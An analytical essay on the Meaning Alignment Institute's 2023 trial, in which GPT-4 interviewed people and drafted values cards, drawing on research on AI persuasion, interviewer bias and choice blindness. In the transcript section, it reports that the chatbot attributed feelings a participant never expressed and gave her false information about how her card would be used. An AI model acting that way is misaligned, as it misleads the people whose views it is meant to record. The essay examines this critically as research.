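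The institute concedes that a rule may have no value beneath it. When that happens, the chatbot may also replace the person's real reason. Suppose a man opposes abortion only because his church forbids it. After a few questions, he might get a card about having wise mentors. He may sincerely value his mentors, but they are not why he gave his original answer. Anyone reading the moral graph would assume they were. The institute does not report how often this happened.

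An interviewer can also pressure people to accept a draft. In the trial, approving a card took one word, while correcting it meant working out what was wrong and going through another round. Participants were doing paid work and had reason to finish. When someone objected, the chatbot could either change the card or explain why it did not need changing, and in the published transcript it explained.

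### One interview, line by line

Klingefjord and colleagues print this transcript because a language model had rated its opening message the most ideological of all those on the abortion question. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as successfully uncovering what the participant attends to. It may not be typical, because they chose an extreme case.

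When the chatbot asked her for a personal experience, she replied with more scripture. It then asked about a difficult decision "where your faith guided you", and she described a time when it had not. She had once thought she was pregnant, and although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself.

The chatbot replied that she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith. She had not said this, and her account suggests her faith had little influence on what she planned to do. The chatbot also shifted its question slightly, from what she paid attention to during a decision to what she pays attention to when she looks back on that time. She answered that she had matured in her faith and no longer considered herself pro-choice.

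When the chatbot asked which feelings, thoughts or moments stood out, she gave her most revealing answer. She said that she now thinks about how others would feel instead of focusing only on herself, and that at the time she had been scared and worried and had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot summarised this by saying that when she makes decisions, she pays attention to her own fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcomes. It had presented her fear during one experience as a habit, and it said she reflects on outcomes when she had actually regretted not doing so.

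The chatbot's next two questions each had two parts and needed only a yes or no. It first asked whether these things opened up new possibilities and helped her towards the right path. She repeated both phrases but added that this would happen if she remembered to look to the Bible. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. Her answer, the last she gave before she saw a card, repeated the question almost word for word and added nothing to it.

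The card was titled "Religious Adherence," and its summary was that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The table compares the card's four lines with the closest things she had written.

| Line on the card | Closest thing she wrote | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions | The Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance | The Bible became religious beliefs in general |
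| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | She was scared and worried; the Bible makes her more confident | She had mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing |
| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | Do what Jesus would want | The chatbot had introduced the idea of aligning actions with religion in its first reply |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions | The outcome of a possible abortion became the consequences of disobeying a religion |

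The card's omissions are just as important. It doesn't mention the sacredness of life, the baby's pain or the Bible. It also leaves out her attention to how others would feel, which was the closest she came to what the method is meant to find. She had learned to look out for this when making a certain kind of real decision, and she had described it in her own words. An interviewer at the School would probably have asked her to describe a time when she had done it.

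Klingefjord and colleagues do not say whether this card was a match from an earlier interview. If it was, "loyalty and blessing" may have been another Christian's phrase rather than GPT-4's guess about her, but it still didn't come from her.

She first responded to the card with "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She still refused, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then told her that the purpose was to understand how her values might guide ChatGPT's conversations with her. When it asked whether the card was accurate for those conversations, she replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting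 her value, and the transcript ends with the card unchanged.

The chatbot gave her wrong information about the project. It had opened the interview by asking for help with how ChatGPT should answer questions like the girl's. According to the institute's October report, the goal was a single model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. Her card joined the same moral graph as everyone else's, where other participants voted on it. Developers could have restricted the card to certain situations, because the graph's links have contexts attached. She had asked for that kind of restriction, but the card had no place to record it.

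Supporters of the method can point to her "Yes exactly". She objected to who the card should apply to, but did not dispute any of its four lines. She was also willing to contradict the chatbot, which makes it less likely that she accepted a false description of herself out of politeness. A card about following one's religion is a fair summary of someone whose first advice was to do what Jesus would want. The method is also meant for people who have trouble putting their values into words, so the chatbot has to suggest some wording.

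This is a good reply to the charge that the card is false, but a weaker defence of the details. Most religious people would accept that obeying God brings a feeling of blessing, whether or not they look for that feeling when they make decisions. According to the card, she does look for it, but nothing she wrote supports this. The chatbot could have asked her about a time when a feeling of blessing had guided her. It could also have shown her which of her sentences each line came from, so she could see that this line had no source.

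### What a conversation with a model can change

A single transcript can show who first used a word, but not whether the conversation changed what the participant believed. Experiments can test for such a change, though none of them used values cards.

The closest early experiment was about memory. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked most of them questions about it, five of which were misleading. Some people answered in a survey, while others answered a chatbot that ran on a language model and confirmed their mistaken answers. The chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as no questioning, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The comparison with the survey matters more here because both asked the same misleading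 questions. It suggests that an interviewer's friendly confirmation can strengthen the effect of a leading question.

Values differ from memories of a robbery and can't be checked against a video. But the trial's questions about personal history relied on memory, and a participant who agreed that she had been "torn" may later remember being torn.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to change people's minds. They asked 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, using a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was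 below five. Another chatbot talked to them about the other four acts without discussing morality.

Average ratings of the acts that people had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Average ratings of the acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 people had any acts in this group. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. The immediate effects were large, at 0.83 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) for leniency and 1.58 for strictness. However, the reported effect on an overall index that combined both directions was only 0.18.

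The design may exaggerate the effects. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled this out, but the sample is small. They also suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than the influence of other people, but they did not test a human persuader. The experiment is better evidence on whether people notice the persuasion. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing and no less likeable than the neutral one, and so gave no sign of noticing.

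GPT-4's instructions in the trial were to find values, not change them, so an experiment with a neutral chatbot is more relevant. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran one with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice to strangers about three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the current city. After each piece of advice, they filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

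Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models' instructions described them as thinking partners and banned them from recommending a decision or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

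The questionnaire contrasts personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on six-point ratings, a moderate effect of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from values to do with success and power. After the third dilemma, the difference had disappeared.

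This set-up closely resembles the trial's. In both, people considered a stranger's dilemma, discussed it briefly with a model that was not supposed to take sides, and then recorded their own values. The shift was gone by the next task, but a values card preserves what someone said during the conversation. If their priorities return to normal half an hour later, the card will still show the shifted ones.

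The experiment has its own limits. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Rahman and colleagues did not include a human conversation partner, who might have shifted people just as much. They cite earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their values was enough to change what they reported. Although people moved in the same direction, their rankings of their values did not become measurably more alike.

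People also borrowed the model's words, though they seldom copied whole phrases. The vocabulary of their advice overlapped about 5 to 7 percentage points more with what the model had written to them than with what it had written to someone else about the same dilemma. In the trial, participants did not need to borrow words, because GPT-4 wrote the card and they only had to agree to it.

In both experiments, people's opinion of the chatbot was a poor indicator of how much it had influenced them. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate their model on qualities such as likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and the ratings did not reliably predict who had shifted. They also describe earlier work in which people who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate shifted their attitudes towards that side. Most of them did not notice, and warnings did not prevent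 the shift. Participants' sense that a chatbot was fair is therefore weak evidence of its fairness.

A model can also misjudge people's values without changing them. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot about their daily lives for a month. A model then used the messages to predict how each person would answer a values questionnaire. Its predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants objected when it drew too much from passing remarks or overlooked their cultural background. Even so, 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

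If GPT-4 had a similar bias in 2023, it might have described an obedient churchgoer's values in terms of personal choice. The "Religious Adherence" card does not show this, since it is about obedience. However, the card that won the most support in that part of the moral graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. Participants may have found it wiser. But they voted after reading a story in which GPT-4 argued for the change, so any such bias could have affected the vote too.

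### Why one interviewer's bias does not average out

Human interviewers influence answers too, and survey researchers have studied how for decades. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse reported in 1971 that Black residents of Detroit, interviewed in 1968, expressed more hostility towards white people when the interviewer was Black than when the interviewer was white. An interviewer's tone of voice, how hard they press for an answer, and what they choose to write down also affect the results. The School's interviewers, who practise asking a leading question, certainly have some influence as well.

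Researchers measure interviewer effects by comparing answers that the same interviewer collected with answers that different interviewers collected. If interviewers had no influence, the answers of two people who spoke to the same one would be no more alike than those of any other two. In practice, their answers are usually slightly correlated, often at around 0.01 or 0.02. The statistician Leslie Kish showed in the 1960s that even this matters, because if each interviewer talks to m people and the correlation is ρ, the variance of the survey's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with no interviewer effects.

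Suppose ρ is 0.02 and 20 people do 25 interviews each. The variance goes up by a factor of 1.48, so the 500 interviews are about as informative as 338 would be without interviewer effects. If one person does all 500, the factor is almost 11 and the interviews are only about as informative as 46. Even 80,000 interviews by that person would be only about as informative as 50, because every extra interview would repeat the same bias.

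A chatbot is like that single interviewer. Among 20 human interviewers, one may hear independence in everything while another hears loyalty, and their errors partly cancel out. If GPT-4 is biased toward finding independence, that bias affects every interview. Nobody has measured ρ for a chatbot that interviews people about values, so the figures only illustrate the problem. But they show that the chatbot's greatest strength, its ability to interview almost any number of people, makes a biased result look more precise without correcting the bias.

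GPT-4 adapted its questions to each participant, but results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that it was still more like one interviewer than many. They measured how similar texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Messages that different people wrote about the same dilemma averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, while the replies that different people received from the same model averaged between 0.88 and 0.90.

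Using several models might help, as using several interviewers does. A project could assign participants at random to different models or prompts and check whether the cards differ. This would reveal some of the bias that cannot be detected with only one chatbot, but not a bias that the models share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three competing companies all moved people in almost the same direction. Human interviewers can also share a bias, especially if the same school trained them, and Kish's formula does not include this either.

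A chatbot's bias is at least easier to correct once somebody has found it, because developers only have to rewrite the prompt.

### Who controls the prompt

This control also lets someone steer interviews deliberately just by editing the prompt, which was the second half of the institute's warning. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a rule in the chatbot's instructions determined whether it argued for strictness or leniency. To steer hundreds of human interviews in the same way, an organisation would have to tell its interviewers what it wanted, and any of them could refuse or make it public.

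The institute and OpenAI both had this kind of control in the trial, because the institute wrote the prompts and OpenAI had trained the model that followed them. OpenAI was also paying for the project, and the values were meant for its own product, so it could have had a commercial interest in values that kept people using ChatGPT or spared the company controversy. There is no evidence that either organisation used the interviews to promote values it preferred, and the institute was open from the start about its preference for values that everyone can relate to.

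The prompts are public, which provides some protection because anyone can read what the institute told GPT-4 to do. But the prompts alone don't show how GPT-4 would behave with a particular person. A model told not to plant values may still add loyalty and blessing to a card.

Participants probably hadn't read the code before they started, so they had to rely on what the chatbot told them. It wrongly told the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card that the card was only for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she gave her final approval after that.

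## How the cards were checked, and what the checks show

Nobody has an independent record of a person's values to compare with a card. The developers of the 2023 trial therefore checked the cards by asking participants about them, first in the chat and then in a survey, and large majorities approved each time.

| Check | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the chat | Whether the card reflected what they valued, with the chance to change it | About 97% reached a card |
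| Survey afterwards | Whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they care about | 89.1% felt well represented |
| Matched cards | Whether the card they shared with other people represented them well | 95% felt it did |
| Place in the moral graph | Whether their value had ended up in a fair position | 89% agreed |

### What each approval can establish

Participants finished editing their cards before voting, so the 97% is mostly a completion rate. It presumably includes the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card, whose final yes was conditional. A better measure would be how many people asked for changes and which lines they changed, because someone who strikes out a line must have compared it with something. The saved chats would show this, but Klingefjord and colleagues do not report it.

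Their survey question was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" People answered on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as agreement. Participants submitted their own value but voted on other people's, so someone with a poor card could have agreed because they liked the values they had voted for.

The result still matters, because the cards would have been hard to defend if most people had said no. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that Republicans endorsed their own values even more strongly than Democrats endorsed theirs. This counts against the suspicion that GPT-4 turned conservative views into something conservatives would reject.

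The institute goes further and says that people endorsed the cards as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses". To support this, it would need to show people their opening message beside their card and ask which better represents what they care about, but the survey question makes no such comparison.

The 95% figure is the most interesting, because participants with a matched card were judging one from a stranger's interview. Either the model was good at finding people with the same value, or the cards were general enough for most people to accept someone else's. The developers could have tested which was true by also showing some participants a card the model had judged not to match. If only 30% accepted that card, the matching would be working, but if 85% did, the 95% figure would be very weak evidence that it was.

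Klingefjord and colleagues believe that further adjustments could raise the figure to 99%. Better matching might achieve this, but so would vaguer cards.

The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that participants were judging only the process, since none of them had used a model trained on the cards. It expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. It planned to generate replies from the cards and ask people whether the replies expressed their values as they had meant them. This check would be harder to pass, because someone could approve a vague card and still dislike a reply generated from it.

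### Three descriptions of the same 89%

Klingefjord and colleagues report that they showed participants their own value and two neighbouring ones from the finished graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one that they had voted less wise. When asked, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position.

An appendix describes the figure differently. In that version, people who had articulated a "less wise" value were asked whether they endorsed the winning, wiser value ahead of their own, and in 89% of cases they did. The appendix refers back to the results, so both passages seem to be about the same survey question. The abstract gives a third version, in which 89% thought the final moral graph was fair.

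Agreeing that a value's position is fair is weaker than preferring the winning value to one's own. A losing candidate can call an election fair and still believe the winner is the wrong person for the job. Participants also saw only three of the 85 cards, so they could not judge the whole graph.

The stronger wording matters because the developers base two further claims on it. They say that most people who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winning value as well as their own card. They also suggest that if people can endorse values wiser than their own, they may be able to check the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than they are. The description in the results supports neither claim. None of the three versions shows whether GPT-4 recorded the person's own value correctly, since people can think an inaccurate card is in a fair place.

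### The test for ideology

Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first message seemed and how well represented that person felt. They had expected that highly ideological people might find the process dishonest and feel that it was trying to convert them. To test this, they used the language model's 1-to-5 ratings of opening messages to sort participants into three groups (not, slightly and very ideological), then compared each group's average answer to the question about whether the values expressed what people care about.

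This is fair evidence that people who arrived with slogans did not leave feeling cheated. But nearly nine in ten participants agreed, so there was little disagreement for the ratings to predict. The ratings would also fail to predict agreement if the cards suited almost anyone.

The developers present the test as evidence of robustness, by which they mean that outsiders would find it hard to push the results towards values they favour. But nobody in the trial tried to influence the results. A direct test would show half the participants a persuasive political campaign before their interviews and check whether their cards differed from those of the other half.

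### The comparison with Pol.is

The developers also tested whether people felt better represented than they would in a simpler consultation. They asked the same survey questions in their two 300-person studies on Pol.is, where participants voted on short statements. Klingefjord and colleagues report that their process scored higher on every relevant question.

The study that used the trial's abortion question is the closer comparison because it covered the same subject. But its voters started with the raw first answers that the interviews were designed to go beyond. In an interview, a woman who wrote that abortion is murder might have gone on to talk about how her decisions affect other people, but Pol.is voters would have seen only her first remark. Voting on such remarks would probably leave people feeling less well represented than a conversation about their own views would.

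The interview also wasn't the only difference in the trial. Participants chose their question from three, received a written card and read stories about people becoming wiser. Any of these could have raised the scores. So could the attention, since people may feel well represented by anyone who asks them several questions in a row. The comparison supports interviewing people over having them vote on statements, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot or a human should do the interviewing.

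### Why people approve of descriptions that could fit anyone

Asking people whether a description fits them is an old method with a well-known weakness. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer called it "personal validation" and described how he showed his introductory psychology class how easily it goes wrong. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book.

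The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Of the 39 students, 34 gave it a 4 or a 5. Dickson and Kelly (1985) give the average as 4.3 in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of later research on what psychologists now call the Barnum or Forer effect. The students rated the test even more highly, and only one gave it less than a 4.

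Forer also had them mark each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted about ten of the 13. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but their opinion of the test was not significantly related to the number they accepted. One student accepted only five statements but gave the test a 4.

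Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge its statements one at a time. All of the trial's published figures come from overall judgements. Asking about each line of a card separately would have taken a minute or two longer and revealed more.

Forer's broader point was that a statement can be true of someone without distinguishing them from anyone else. Nearly everyone sometimes doubts their decisions, so agreeing that you do confirms very little. He thought a method of describing people should have to make a variety of predictions that tell them apart.

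In one way, values cards are even easier to accept than Forer's sketch, which described students as insecure inside. Because the chatbot looks for relatable motives, the cards tend to describe people in ways they like. A parent shown the card "Inspiring Discipline", which mentions role models and a sense of achievement, has little reason to object.

However, Forer ignored what his students had written, while GPT-4 worked from what each participant typed. People would approve of accurate cards too, so the Barnum effect shows only that approval rates of 89% or 95% are compatible with both accurate and vague cards.

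### Defending an answer one never gave

People also sometimes fail to notice when someone gives them back the wrong answer as their own, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, participants looked at pictures of two women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the picture and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't detected 70% by the end. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the swapped-in face had.

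An experiment on moral opinions is closer to a values interview. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). The experimenters used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from large-scale email surveillance now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

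Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, either at once or when the experimenters explained the trick, and accepted the rest. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Even when participants had chosen an extreme answer (1 or 9), they missed the reversal 31% of the time. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at catching the change.

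After a participant had read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summed it up in a question such as "so you do agree that…?". In the trial, GPT-4 also summarised people's views before asking them something. In both cases, a person who agrees may be relying more on the summary than on their own opinion.

Later studies suggest that choice blindness is common but not total. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, though 72% of participants missed at least one of three. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), Argentines were less confident about their altered answers to political statements, even when they did not report a change. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that people covertly detect some swaps. A participant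 might likewise feel slightly unsure about a values card and approve it anyway. Asking participants how confident they are in each line could reveal some of that doubt.

The experiments undermine the assumption that people in the trial would have objected if a card had been wrong. However, nobody tricked the trial's participants, and most of them may have read their cards carefully.

### Whether specific cards are safer

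Supporters of the cards can reply that a list of attentional policies is more specific than a horoscope. "Embodied Authenticity" describes someone who notices whether their body feels open or tight as they speak. Many people never do this and would presumably say so. Participants could also change any line they disliked, which Forer's students could not do. If they left a card unchanged, the simplest explanation is that they found nothing wrong with it.

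This is a reasonable reply for a card like that one, but other cards are much less specific, and concreteness may help less than one would expect. Hall and colleagues gave half their participants abstract principles and the other half current issues, such as whether Israel's violence in its conflict with Hamas was defensible. They expected people to catch more of the reversals on current issues. People corrected 50% of the reversals on current issues and 44% of those on principles, but the difference was not reliable. Concreteness seemed to help only the politically active, who already knew the issues well. By the same reasoning, someone who has thought a lot about honesty might spot a wrong line on an honesty card, while someone who needs an interviewer's help to find their values might not.

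The trial itself provides some evidence on how specific the cards were, although the developers collected it for another purpose. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants six cards, some from the question the participant had chosen and some from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to the chosen question. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. The developers take this as a sign that, as they had hoped, values apply beyond the situation in which someone first describes them.

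It could also mean that the cards were too general to belong to any particular question. If a card from a conversation about rioters' weapons suits a frightened girl as well as a card from a conversation about abortion does, we may not learn much about either topic from it. The test cannot settle this, because the system picked the six cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, which may have removed the cards that would have looked out of place.

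The chance to edit protects people only if they notice a problem and think it is worth another round of chat. It still protects them from large mistakes, because people can recognise a description that is plainly unlike them. The best evidence for this comes from a study that used decoys.

### A study with deliberate opposites

In their month-long chat study, Yun and colleagues also showed people deliberately wrong pictures of their values. The 20 participants were in their twenties, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and had 15 cultural identities among them. Each exchanged about 160 messages with the chatbot, called Day, which acted as a curious friend and was not instructed to ask about values. The questionnaire they filled in had 57 items and scored 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature.

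In an interview afterwards, participants read answers to five questions. One was about wealth, one was about community and individual freedom, and three were questions the participants would ask a possible friend. A model had written four answers to each question, each in a different role. Participants rated each answer from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me", without knowing which role the model had taken. The table shows the average ratings.

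| Role the model played | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, based on the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant, based on the questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Someone with random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the answers based on their chats 77 overall and the opposite answers 35. They did not accept everything, which supports the view that participants in the 2023 trial would have rejected a card that was badly wrong.

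The answers based on random values are a better guide to smaller errors. The model had no information about the participant when it wrote them, yet they scored 51. Some people gave them middling ratings because the answers were pleasant and general, much as Forer would have predicted. The ratings also reflect style as well as values, since an answer could seem wrong because of its tone. One participant said a bad attempt at Italian slang gave the imitation away.

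The model predicted 30% of people's questionnaire answers exactly and 64% to within one point. Two random answers on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Some of its evidence was thin. For example, it inferred that one man did not care about being wealthy partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

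Participants then compared charts of their values in pairs, again without knowing the source of each. Yun and colleagues made an opposite of each chart by moving every value above the person's average to equally far below it. Participants compared their questionnaire chart with its opposite and the model's chart with its opposite, but the paper gives no counts for these two rounds. In the last round, they chose between the questionnaire chart and the model's, and 15 of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. With so few people, the true share who would prefer the questionnaire chart could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

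The five who chose the model's chart show that self-reports are imperfect too. One had misread some of the questions. Another thought Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle and said that a second time she might answer more boldly, as the model had.

However, the model's explanations could lead people to abandon their own answers. One man had said that his country's security and stability were important to him. The model gave this a low score because he had never mentioned it, and explained, in his voice, that he didn't really think about it. After reading this, he decided it was true. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 also presented at least one card with an explanation of why it fitted, so participants may have approved partly because the explanation was persuasive.

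The study is most useful as a model for a better check, because the researchers gave people wrong descriptions to reject as well as plausible ones to accept. It had no human interviewer and no values cards, and Day wasn't trying to find anyone's values.

### A test that could decide between them

The decoys in a test of values cards should be harder to reject than a card describing the opposite of the person's values. The best decoys are probably other people's real cards, because a useful card should fit its owner better than it fits a stranger with a similar story.

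Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign half to a chatbot and half to 20 human interviewers with the School for Social Design's training. Everyone starts with a meaningful moment in their own life, so the opening question can't explain any difference between the groups. The interviews are by voice because typing removes much of what a human interviewer is supposed to offer. Each interviewer drafts a card, which participants don't see yet. An editor who doesn't know which interviewer wrote it removes details of the story and makes the style consistent.

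Four weeks later, perhaps 800 of them return for a second interview and tell a different story from the same part of their life. Half of each original group now gets a human interviewer and half a chatbot. Nobody gets the same interviewer twice, and people who have two chatbot interviews talk to models from different companies. Without knowing who conducted the interviews, judges then decide whether each person's two cards express the same value. They also judge pairs of cards from different people with similar stories, which shows how often two cards match by coincidence.

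After the second interview, each participant sees five cards and picks the one that describes them best. One is their own card from the first interview, three belong to other people who described similar situations, and one was written by the researchers to suit almost anyone. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Participants then go through their own card line by line and describe a recent occasion when they paid attention to each thing on it. This part comes last so that the cards can't influence the second interview.

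With 400 people in each original group, the test would be large enough to be useful. The researchers would have about a three in four chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points between human and chatbot interviewers in the share of people who pick their own card. If there were no real difference, they would have a better than four in five chance of ruling out a human advantage that large. These estimates assume that about 60% of people pick their own card and that the answers each human interviewer collects are slightly correlated (0.02).

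| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| People pick out cards from human interviewers clearly more often, and second interviews confirm those cards more often | Human interviewers |
| The chatbot's cards do as well on both measures, or better | The chatbot, since it costs less and can interview more people |
| Two chatbots agree with each other, but people seldom recognise the chatbots' cards | Human interviewers, if people recognise theirs more often, because the chatbots probably share a bias |
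| People choose the card written to suit anyone as often as their own | Neither, because the cards do not tell people apart |
| A person's two cards match no more often than cards from two different people | Neither, because the cards depend too much on the particular conversation |

People might recognise cards from human interviewers more easily, while the chatbots' cards are more consistent. In that case, recognition should probably count for more, because a biased interviewer can make the same mistake every time. Some people will also have changed in four weeks, or have two values that matter in the same part of life. Both would lower the number of matches, but random assignment should make them about equally common in every group.

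The test would not be very expensive. It needs about 900 human interviews, including those with people who don't return. At half an hour each and $30 an hour, the interviewers would cost $13,500. Participants would spend about 1,100 hours on the test, allowing 45 minutes for the second session, and paying them $12 an hour would cost $13,200. Together that is $26,700, a little over a quarter of the $100,000 that OpenAI gave the 2023 trial. Training, editing and judging would cost extra.

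## Whether the conversation matters apart from the card

People may benefit from putting a value into words in an interview, and a card may carry weight in a public process only because its owner helped to make it. A test that compares only cards would miss either effect, so a model could pass it by predicting people's cards perfectly, without interviewing anyone.

The trial's developers have made statements that support both views. In his talk about the method, Klingefjord called the moral graph a "data object", and he and his colleagues write of taking "a snapshot of what humans care about" and training a model on it. But they insist that "it matters how we come up with the answer", because the people who use AI systems should broadly endorse what the systems are trying to do. They criticise the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they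 knew more and thought faster. They think this treats people as "black boxes", because the AI would watch them and simulate their wishes.

### What participants said they gained

In the survey after the trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 70.3% felt they had learned something about other people's values and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. One participant called reflecting on their own values "a most rewarding experience".

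Of these gains, only clarity could have come from the interview, because participants talked only to GPT-4 during it and heard nothing about anyone else. But clarity could also have come from other steps, since by the time of the survey participants had also read their own card, picked out wise values and judged three stories. Some may have understood their own view better after seeing a rival one.

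Klingefjord and colleagues compare this stage to deliberative democracy, in which citizens learn from one another before they decide. But the participants never exchanged a word, so what they learned about others, and the respect they gained, must have come from the cards and stories. GPT-4 had worded the values on the cards and made up the stories. A participant who read the card "Religious Adherence" would not have seen its owner's opening message, which called abortion murder. If the card was accurate, it helped the reader understand her better than that slogan would have, but if GPT-4 had softened her views, the reader respected her partly for views she didn't hold.

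The institute writes in its summary that 75% gained respect "for those across the political divide", but its survey question was about other participants in general. It does not say whether anyone knew the politics of the people whose cards they read. Republicans reported more clarity than Democrats but less respect.

Participants reported these feelings minutes after a paid session. There was no comparison group that spent the same fifteen minutes writing about the question alone, which might have clarified their thinking just as well. It would also help to know whether participants could still explain their value a month later without the card, since someone who receives a neat summary may feel clearer without having learned to explain the value themselves.

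### What the interviewer learns

The School for Social Design promised much of the benefit to the person asking the questions. Its textbook tells students they will have "gained an empathy about values", made new friends and learned practices they can teach to others. Edelman also reported that students came to admire their parents, children and friends through interviewing others. The person answering gets a conversation that can be intimate and a finished sentence to take away. All of these claims come from the people who ran the course, and nobody seems to have measured the benefits.

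The School's most concrete example is Will, who worked on a financial app called Even. Users' goal was to get a cheap loan. According to the School, Will led a redesign around what becoming financially empowered meant to them, and the company could then use surveys to check whether the app supported that. A designer could get the same list of values from a chatbot. It is an open question whether he would understand the list as well, or care about it as much, without having heard the stories behind it.

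When a chatbot conducts the interviews, nobody gains what an interviewer would. Five hundred interviews at the School would mean 500 occasions on which somebody listened closely to another person for at least ten minutes, whereas the trial had none. Reading other people's cards made up for some of this and reached far more people than a course could, but it doesn't teach anyone how to ask a neighbour what values lie behind a slogan.

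A project could try to keep both benefits by having participants interview each other while a chatbot suggests questions and drafts the cards. This would roughly double the time each participant spends and bring back the weaknesses of untrained interviewers, so it would hardly be worthwhile for a company that only wants training data. But in a town divided over housing, where people have to go on living together, what the interviewers learn might be worth more than the cards.

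### Cards that no one was interviewed for

After the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute moved closer to treating cards as data. Its project list includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open model, marked as funded and in progress. The case for the project rests on Klingefjord's report, on the institute's page about "wise AI", that current models show "a rich understanding of human values" but do not reliably apply it in their replies. If that is right, a developer can draw the values out of a model and then train the model to use them.

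Klingefjord raised $5,550 for this on the funding site Manifund, $5,000 of it from his co-author Ryan Lowe. He promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, with paid crowd workers to evaluate the model. In his final report on the grant, he gave no results, wrote that other funders had covered the project, and referred readers to the newsletter.

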